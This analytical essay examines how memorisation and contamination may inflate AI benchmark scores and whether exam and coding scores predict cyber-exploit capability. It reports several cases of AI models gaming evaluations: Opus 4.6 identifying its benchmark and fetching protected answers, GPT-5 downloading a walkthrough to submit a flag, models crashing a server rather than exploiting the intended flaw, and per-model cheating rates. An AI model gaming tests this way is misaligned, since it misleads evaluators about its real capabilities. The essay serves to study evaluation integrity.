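Rewriting a question so that its answer changes is a more direct test of whether memory raises the score. Anthropic did this for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A search of the training data had found most of the question-and-answer pairs, despite filters that removed the benchmark's images. Anthropic rewrote 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an independent analysis of the report, gives these scores:

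| Model | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 83.2% | 85.1% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.2% | 85.1% | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 80.2% | 88.1% | +7.9 |

A model that relied on memorised answers should do worse on the rewritten questions, but no model did. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

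That is reasonable, but the test could miss an effect of several points. All three models improved, so the rewritten questions may have been easier, which would hide some of the drop in score from losing memorised answers. If GPT-5.4 Pro's gain of 7.9 points reflects how much easier they were, Mythos Preview gained 6 points less than it should have. With only about 100 questions, a difference that size could easily be chance. Remembering the paper behind a chart could also help a model on both versions of a question, which the test would not detect.

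Even so, 6 points would be small next to Mythos Preview's 24.6-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark without tools. Most of these answers were in the training data, yet changing them did not visibly lower the model's score, so answers can be in the training data without inflating the score.

Anthropic could not run the same check on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images with academic questions. Many of its images were in the training data, mostly through textbooks and homework sites. Only a few of its questions, mainly about charts, were easy to rewrite at similar difficulty. Testing only those would have biased the result, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of its report.

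A new exam avoids the problem of rewriting. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21–22 March, after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.2% for GPT-5.4. Memorised answers can't explain the improvement over Opus 4.6. The exam has only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third judge found no fault in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions. The result shows that Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4.6 at mathematical proofs, but not how many answers to Humanity's Last Exam it remembered.

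### BrowseComp without a browser

Anthropic believes some leaked BrowseComp answers probably entered the training data. It therefore ran Mythos Preview with no tools and its separate thinking stage switched off, and the model still scored 24.0%. A correct answer without a search suggests the model already had some of the information.

With that stage switched off, the model still reasoned in its visible answer. In some transcripts it worked systematically through possibilities from its general knowledge for more than 5,000 tokens. Among transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, 15.1% of the answers were correct, which Anthropic calls "likely a better upper bound" on memorisation of the benchmark. The true figure may be lower, because a short correct answer can also come from ordinary knowledge or a good guess. It could also be higher, because a model may write at length before stating an answer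 it remembers.

Without memorised answers, the model might have scored about 84.6%, only 2.3 points below its full score of 86.9%. This estimate assumes that it remembered 15.1% of the answers and got all of those right, and that the remembered questions were no harder than the others. Under these assumptions, it solved 84.6% of the other questions (71.8 / 84.9) and would have solved about the same share of the remembered ones by searching. Subtracting 15.1 points from the full score gives 71.8%, which would be the score without memory only if the model could not have found any of the remembered answers by searching.

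The calculation still leaves out partial memories. A model may be unable to name the answer unaided but remember enough to choose a good search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in agents' queries came from, using a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. For every model, more than half of the queries started from information the model had produced itself rather than found.

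The same study tested models without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4%. When the researchers restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, all six models tested did worse than they had without tools, and their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%.

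A failed search can make a model abandon a correct answer it remembered, so the benefits of memory and search don't simply add together. Dropping a guess that no document supports is often sensible, though the study treats it as a weakness in the agents. Some of the remaining documents were also chosen to be misleading.

*LiveBrowseComp* then introduces a refreshed test of 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published within the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. All models scored below 2% without tools, and their scores with search were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. The models' ranking also changed. People needed similar effort on both tests, which suggests that the new questions are not much harder in themselves.

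These falls are larger than you would expect from closed-book scores alone. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall was within the reported range, its score dropped by more than the 20.4% of questions it could answer without tools. Partial memories may account for the rest, but recent and obscure pages may also be harder for an agent's search tool to find. Anthropic's 15.1% is therefore a poor guide to how far Mythos Preview's score would fall on fresh questions.

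### Answers found during the test

A model may also look up published answers during the test, as on SWE-bench Pro. Such lookups could affect Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (64.7%), but not its score without tools (56.8%).

In the run with tools, Anthropic blocked the model from opening any web address containing certain strings. The blocklist covered the exam's own site, Hugging Face, several homework sites, and particular papers and posts that discuss the questions. Opus 4.6 also reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the review confirmed that the model had retrieved it from a source about the exam.

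Blocklists cover only known sources, so the transcript review is needed to catch new copies. Both measures can also push a score below what the model could earn without leaked answers. Blocking all of Hugging Face removes useful technical pages along with the exam, and a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it.

After a better detector flagged 11 of Opus 4.6's BrowseComp answers in a multi-agent run, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got eight of the 11 right, so the corrected score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points, since the benchmark has 1,266 problems.

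*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's investigation, reports that most of these leaks were ordinary ones in papers and blog posts. In two runs, however, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* also describes. Blocking pages that discuss the questions may not stop a model that looks for the answer key.

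Leaks are more common on older exams. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined six sets of medical and scientific questions, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. They distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. They used another AI model to classify whether a page gave the answer away. When checked against human labels on one dataset, the model identified 83.3% of such cases with no false positives.

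The agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. It scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. In the main group of questions where it had found the answer, it got 97.5% right, compared with 84.4% where the search had only pointed to benchmark material. If the two groups were equally difficult, and the same difference applied to every question with a retrieved answer, those answers added about 3 points to the overall score. If the agent would have done no better on those questions without the retrieved answers than it did without search, they added about 6 points. Either way, most of the 15-point gain from search would be genuine.

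Answers to Humanity's Last Exam were harder to find. The agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of 149 biology and chemistry questions, so copying them could have added at most 2 points to its score of 24.8%. Wang and colleagues estimate inflation of up to 4% on this subset, which presumably includes weaker forms of leakage. Their agent also had no blocklist like Anthropic's. Retrieved answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of Mythos Preview's score with tools, unless the model was far better at finding them and the transcript review missed most cases.

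### From exam scores to cyber skill

The table repeats the earlier forecast, using these tests in place of coding scores. For each test, it applies the odds ratio between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.6's cyber results. The Olympiad awards partial credit, so its odds ratio is only a rough measure.

| Test | Odds ratio | CyberGym forecast | ExploitGym forecast | Firefox forecast, any progress |
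|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.3 | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2.0 | 85% | 3% | 26% |
| 2026 Olympiad | 55 | 99% | 49% | 91% |
| Actual score | — | 83% | 17% | 84% |

Humanity's Last Exam scores predict CyberGym results well but predict results on both exploit tests very poorly. The Olympiad is the one test here that the model can't have memorised. Its scores predict the Firefox result closely but overestimate the ExploitGym result almost threefold, so being free of contamination doesn't make a test a good proxy for cyber skill.

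Correcting for memorisation changes the forecast less than the choice of test does. If 10 of Mythos Preview's 56.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam came from memorised answers, and none of Opus 4.6's did, the Firefox forecast would fall from 26% to 19%. Using the Olympiad instead of Humanity's Last Exam raises the forecast to 91%. On BrowseComp, an advantage of just over 3 points from memorised answers would erase Mythos Preview's lead, so that lead can hardly support any forecast. Anthropic considers BrowseComp close to saturation.

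Later models' scores show the same weakness. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5 55.5% and Opus 5 54.9%, a difference of only 0.6 points. Yet Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, produced working Firefox exploits 36 percentage points more often than Opus 5. The exam comparison is slightly inexact because Opus 4.8 served as a fallback for Fable 5.

Browsing is more closely related to an attack, since an intruder may need to research a target or look up a newly disclosed flaw. One of the six sources for *LiveBrowseComp* is a public database of software vulnerabilities. A refreshed test of this kind could give some indication of how well a model gathers unfamiliar information, whereas BrowseComp scores also reflect what the model already knows. It would not show whether the model could turn that information into a working exploit.

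## Memorisation in the cyber tests themselves

The forecasts from coding and exam scores have so far treated cyber scores as the true values to predict. But most public cyber tests use old competition puzzles or known flaws, so memorisation may have raised those scores too. The coding forecasts were far too low for the exploit tests, but if Mythos Preview remembered many of the exploits, those forecasts may have been closer to its real skill than they seemed.

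### What a model could remember

According to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the organisers of four competitions published their challenges with detailed write-ups. Each Cybench flag is a fixed string, so a model that had memorised the flag could submit it without breaking into anything.

CyberGym is harder to pass from memory. The software vulnerabilities it uses and their fixes became public between January 2017 and April 2025, but a model has to produce a file that triggers the crash. About two-thirds of the reference files are longer than 100 bytes, and the largest exceed a megabyte. A model is unlikely to reproduce such a file from memory, though remembering the fix could lead it to the faulty code.

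ExploitBench and ExploitGym generate new secrets for every run, so memorisation would help a model only if it remembered the method. ExploitGym's Linux tasks are the most exposed to memorisation because some come from kernelCTF, a Google programme whose entries include a working exploit and a detailed explanation. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) say in *ExploitGym* that complete solutions to the benchmark's tasks are not broadly available.

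Their results for each type of software allow a crude filter, which drops the most exposed tasks and compares the two models again.

| Tasks kept | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 898 | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 |
| Without the Linux kernel (705) | 2.0% | 20.6% | 13 |
| Without the kernel and the V8 browser engine (520) | 2.3% | 20.6% | 11 |

The odds ratio hardly changes and stays far above the 2.7 predicted from the coding and agentic scores. Memorised kernel and browser exploits therefore can't explain why the coding forecast was too low. The remaining 520 tasks involve ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL. Some of the flaws in these programs may also have published exploits, so this filter removes only the most obvious cases of exposure to them.

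### Scores before and after the training cutoff

If memory helps, a model should do better on tasks published before its training cutoff than on later ones. *Cybench* cites an early case from a university competition. One of the Claude 3 models beat the median human score in the 2022 finals but got no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its cutoff. However, the 2023 finals may also have been harder.

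Cybench's first results were mostly free of memorisation, because nearly all the successful runs were on tasks released after the model's training cutoff. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, so exposure cannot be ruled out. Later models could have trained on the write-ups for every task. According to Irregular, the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and some older models' scores in that series include a downward correction for contamination.

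*CyberGym* has the most systematic comparison. It divides the flaws by whether they became public before or after each model's knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

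None of the differences is statistically significant. If the four models had solved the later tasks at the same rates as the earlier ones, they would have solved about 36 in total, and they solved 32. Memorisation clearly didn't produce most of these scores, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1's results are compatible with a drop of anywhere from almost zero to about eight points, and eight points would be most of its score.

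GPT-4.1 also attempted the tasks without a description of the flaw. Memory should help most without one, because the model has to know or discover where the flaw is. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws overall and 3.5% (5 of 142) of the later ones. With only five successes, the true rate for later flaws could be from about 1% to 8%.

All these models scored below 13%, so their results are weak evidence of how much memorisation contributes to a score above 80%. Researchers also can't use CyberGym to repeat the comparison on newer models trained on data from after April 2025, because it has no vulnerabilities from after those models' training cutoffs.

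### Solutions found during the test

A model with internet access can also look up a published solution. In late 2025, CAISI built an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports that models solved Cybench tasks by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of runs. CAISI confirmed three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for "HTB", the marker that identifies a flag, and submitted the string it found.

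The 0.3% rate covers many models that made no such lookups, so GPT-5's rate must have been higher. If GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 tasks once, its three lookups would have raised its score by at most 7.5 points. CAISI ran some models several times per task, and the effect would be smaller if GPT-5 was one of them.

Agents seem to have gained the ability to find solutions online as they became more capable. When Cybench gave models web search in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task and GPT-4o solved one fewer. Old comparisons with and without internet access therefore don't show how much a current model would gain from it.

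CAISI's records also contain some evidence that models had not memorised the flags. All 14 models in one analysis tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, and no guess was right. If these models had remembered many of the flags, some guesses should have succeeded. They may still have remembered how to solve the challenges.

Shortcuts that don't use published solutions can inflate a score more than those that do. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, models passed at least 4.8% of runs by overwhelming the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Blocking internet access would not have prevented this, because the attack involved only the target.

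The AI Security Institute found that models differed widely in how often they tried to break the rules of its capture-the-flag tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. The institute's definition, which CyberScoop quotes, covers any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, so the rates include attacks on the test infrastructure as well as searches for answers. The rates count attempts, many of which may have failed.

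The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It attributes much of the variation in cheating to training methods, so uncorrected cheating could distort comparisons between developers more than comparisons between one developer's successive models.

### Recall in exploit tests

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that their grading does not reward memorisation. The grader runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout and new random values each time, and gives credit only if it works all three times. In 615 runs, they found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it.

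Changing the address layout protects against hard-coded addresses, which models may have guessed or read during the session, but not against a remembered exploit. A good browser exploit finds the addresses it needs while it runs, so it would also work under a new layout. The model would have to adapt it to the grader's functions, but that is much easier than inventing it. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they haven't proved there was no memorisation. In the reliable runs that got beyond a crash, they saw agents read the patch, identify the broken assumption and build on it with general techniques from their training.

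Other evidence from ExploitBench counts against simple recitation. Every developer could have trained on the public write-ups, but only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code in Lee and Brumley's tests, and GPT-5.5 did so through only one flaw. Mythos Preview might just remember more than the others, but in one case it completed an attack route that it can't have copied from the original exploit, because Lee and the exploit's author had privately discussed that route and rejected it as too complex.

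ExploitGym uses AI judges to review successful runs. The judges are meant to reject any run that exploits a different flaw or reproduces a known public exploit. Two researchers checked the judges by labelling 58 runs by hand. One judge's verdicts matched their labels on all 58 runs and the other's on 56. However, the researchers recorded only whether the exploit used the intended flaw. A remembered exploit for that flaw would count as correct, so the check doesn't show how well the judges detect remembered exploits.

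A better safeguard is to test the model on a flaw it can't have read about. In one ExploitGym task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line program that triggers a V8 flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The program crashed only a debugging build and did no harm to the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out that the bug depended on the type of object it passed in, used this to read memory, and eventually ran code on the target. It failed when Wang and colleagues restored the standard defences. This is only one case, but it shows that a model can build a complex exploit without having seen the flaw in training.

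### Private, new and more recent tasks

Irregular keeps its single-skill challenges private and designs them to avoid overlap with public ones. Scores on its hardest tier jumped in late 2025, when Cybench scores also rose sharply, so memorised write-ups probably didn't cause most of Cybench's rise. The comparison is rough because Irregular used different models and harnesses at different times, and outsiders can't check its private tasks for errors.

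Newly written challenges give similar protection until people publish solutions. A model can't have seen the solution to a new challenge, though it may have seen the technique that solves it. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges for Google DeepMind's evaluation framework. Each is worth two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* uses flaws collected after the period CyberGym originally covered. In 60 of its tasks, the model gets a program and must find an input that crashes the program, without a description of the flaw. In another 56, it gets the crashing input and must repair the code. The current version, from November 2026, runs without internet access.

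A newer model's training data can include flaws more recent than any in CyberGym. Claude Opus 5's training data, for example, extends more than a year past CyberGym's last flaw. The ranking doesn't separate flaws from before and after each model's cutoff, so it can't show how much memorisation contributed to the results.

The overall CyberBench score would also be a poor measure for testing whether coding scores predict offensive capability. Nearly half the tasks are repairs, which are coding tasks, so the score would correlate with coding benchmarks even if coding skill were unrelated to finding flaws. The benchmark also counts refusals as failures, so a model can score below its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% in an entry that appears to use Anthropic's exemption for security researchers.

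When a model searches current software for unknown flaws, the answers can't be in its training data. The CyberGym paper reports running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 open-source projects, where GPT-4.1 found 7 confirmed new flaws and GPT-5 found 22. GPT-5 also did better on the CyberGym benchmark, solving 22.0% of a subset with high reasoning effort, compared with about 9% of the full benchmark for GPT-4.1. The paper concludes that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world capability, but a comparison of two models shows only that the rankings agreed once.

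This kind of test has no fixed maximum score, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in the software. People must also check every crash by hand. Maintainers then fix the flaws, so a later model can't take the same test.

### Filtering cyber scores

Anthropic's published filter results for Mythos Preview cover three versions of SWE-bench and no cyber tests. Epoch AI adjusted several cyber benchmarks for vague descriptions or impossible tasks before combining them in the Cyber-ECI, but lists no adjustment for memorisation. Developers may screen their cyber tests internally. The nearest published equivalents to a memorisation filter for cyber tests are the corrected Cybench scores for older models and ExploitGym's rule against reproducing public exploits. Neither comes with filtered and unfiltered scores for the same models.

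Anthropic's method would also need changes. Its auditor compares a model's patch with the gold patch, but all correct solutions to a given Cybench task end in the same flag, so an auditor would have to compare the model's steps with published write-ups. On CyberGym, it could compare the model's crashing file with the reference file. Most ExploitGym tasks have no reference exploit to compare against. Splitting tasks by date avoids these difficulties, but only if the benchmark keeps adding new vulnerabilities.

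### What memorisation does to the correlation

Suppose models' true coding scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and memorisation adds an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If this amount is unrelated to true skill and affects only the coding scores, the measured slope between coding and cyber scores shrinks:

measured slope = true slope × 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8 × true slope

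For example, if cyber skill rises by 1.5 points for each point of real coding skill, the measured slope will be only 1.2. A developer that applies this slope to a real coding gain of 10 points will forecast a cyber gain of 12 points instead of 15. Memorisation changes the slope only if it adds more to some models' coding scores than to others.

The effect is different if memory inflates both scores. A model that retains more public code might remember more SWE-bench fixes and more published exploits, which would raise both scores without any shared skill. The table assumes that true cyber scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the amount memory adds to them has a standard deviation of 5 points.

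| What memory inflates | Measured correlation if the true one is 0 | Measured correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither score | 0 | 0.60 |
| Coding scores only | 0 | 0.54 |
| Both, independently | 0 | 0.48 |
| Both, by the same amount for each model | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The same, after a filter removes half the coding inflation | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| The same, after a filter removes all the coding inflation | 0 | 0.54 |

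A perfect filter on the coding scores would remove the false part of the correlation even with unfiltered cyber scores, because there would be no coding inflation left for the cyber inflation to correlate with. A filter that misses half the coding inflation would leave about half of the false correlation. SWE-bench Verified uses Python projects and CyberGym uses mostly C and C++, so a model can't remember the same fix for both. The coding and cyber tests probably have more in common through broad familiarity with public code, which Anthropic's auditor would miss because it looks for copied solutions.

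The false correlation in this example is small compared with measured correlations. In Pimpale and colleagues' data, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench scores had a correlation of about 0.89. If shared exposure of this size had inflated both scores, the true correlation would still be about 0.86. Memorisation would have to vary much more between models than in this example to produce most of that correlation.

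### When memory is a real capability

Removing every recalled solution from a cyber test could make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a remembered exploit can still work on any unpatched system. A remembered SWE-bench fix, by contrast, has almost no practical value, because the project already contains it.

A model that recites a public exploit adds little for an experienced attacker, who can find the exploit with a search engine. The model adds more if it can adapt the exploit to a different system. For example, a different version or configuration of the Linux kernel can force an attacker to use a different approach. A novice who can't adapt the exploit would gain far more from such a model than from the published code alone.

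Remembered techniques are useful even against new flaws. With standard defences on, some agents in ExploitGym escaped V8's memory sandbox using methods that security researchers had already published, such as altering the engine's compiled regular expressions. Human experts learn these methods from the same write-ups, so a filter that counted their use as memorisation would remove much of what makes an expert good at exploitation.

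Remembering a particular flaw is weak evidence that a model can find new ones. Tests of vulnerability discovery should therefore exclude flaws the model could have read about, but tests of attacks on outdated systems should include them. A remembered flag is useless in both cases because a real target would not normally contain it.

Memorisation also helps least just after a flaw becomes public, when many systems still lack the fix. A model trained earlier can't have memorised an exploit, so it has to develop one from the patch. ExploitBench tests this skill, but its flaws date from 2024 onwards, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Using patches released after each model's training cutoff would remove that advantage.
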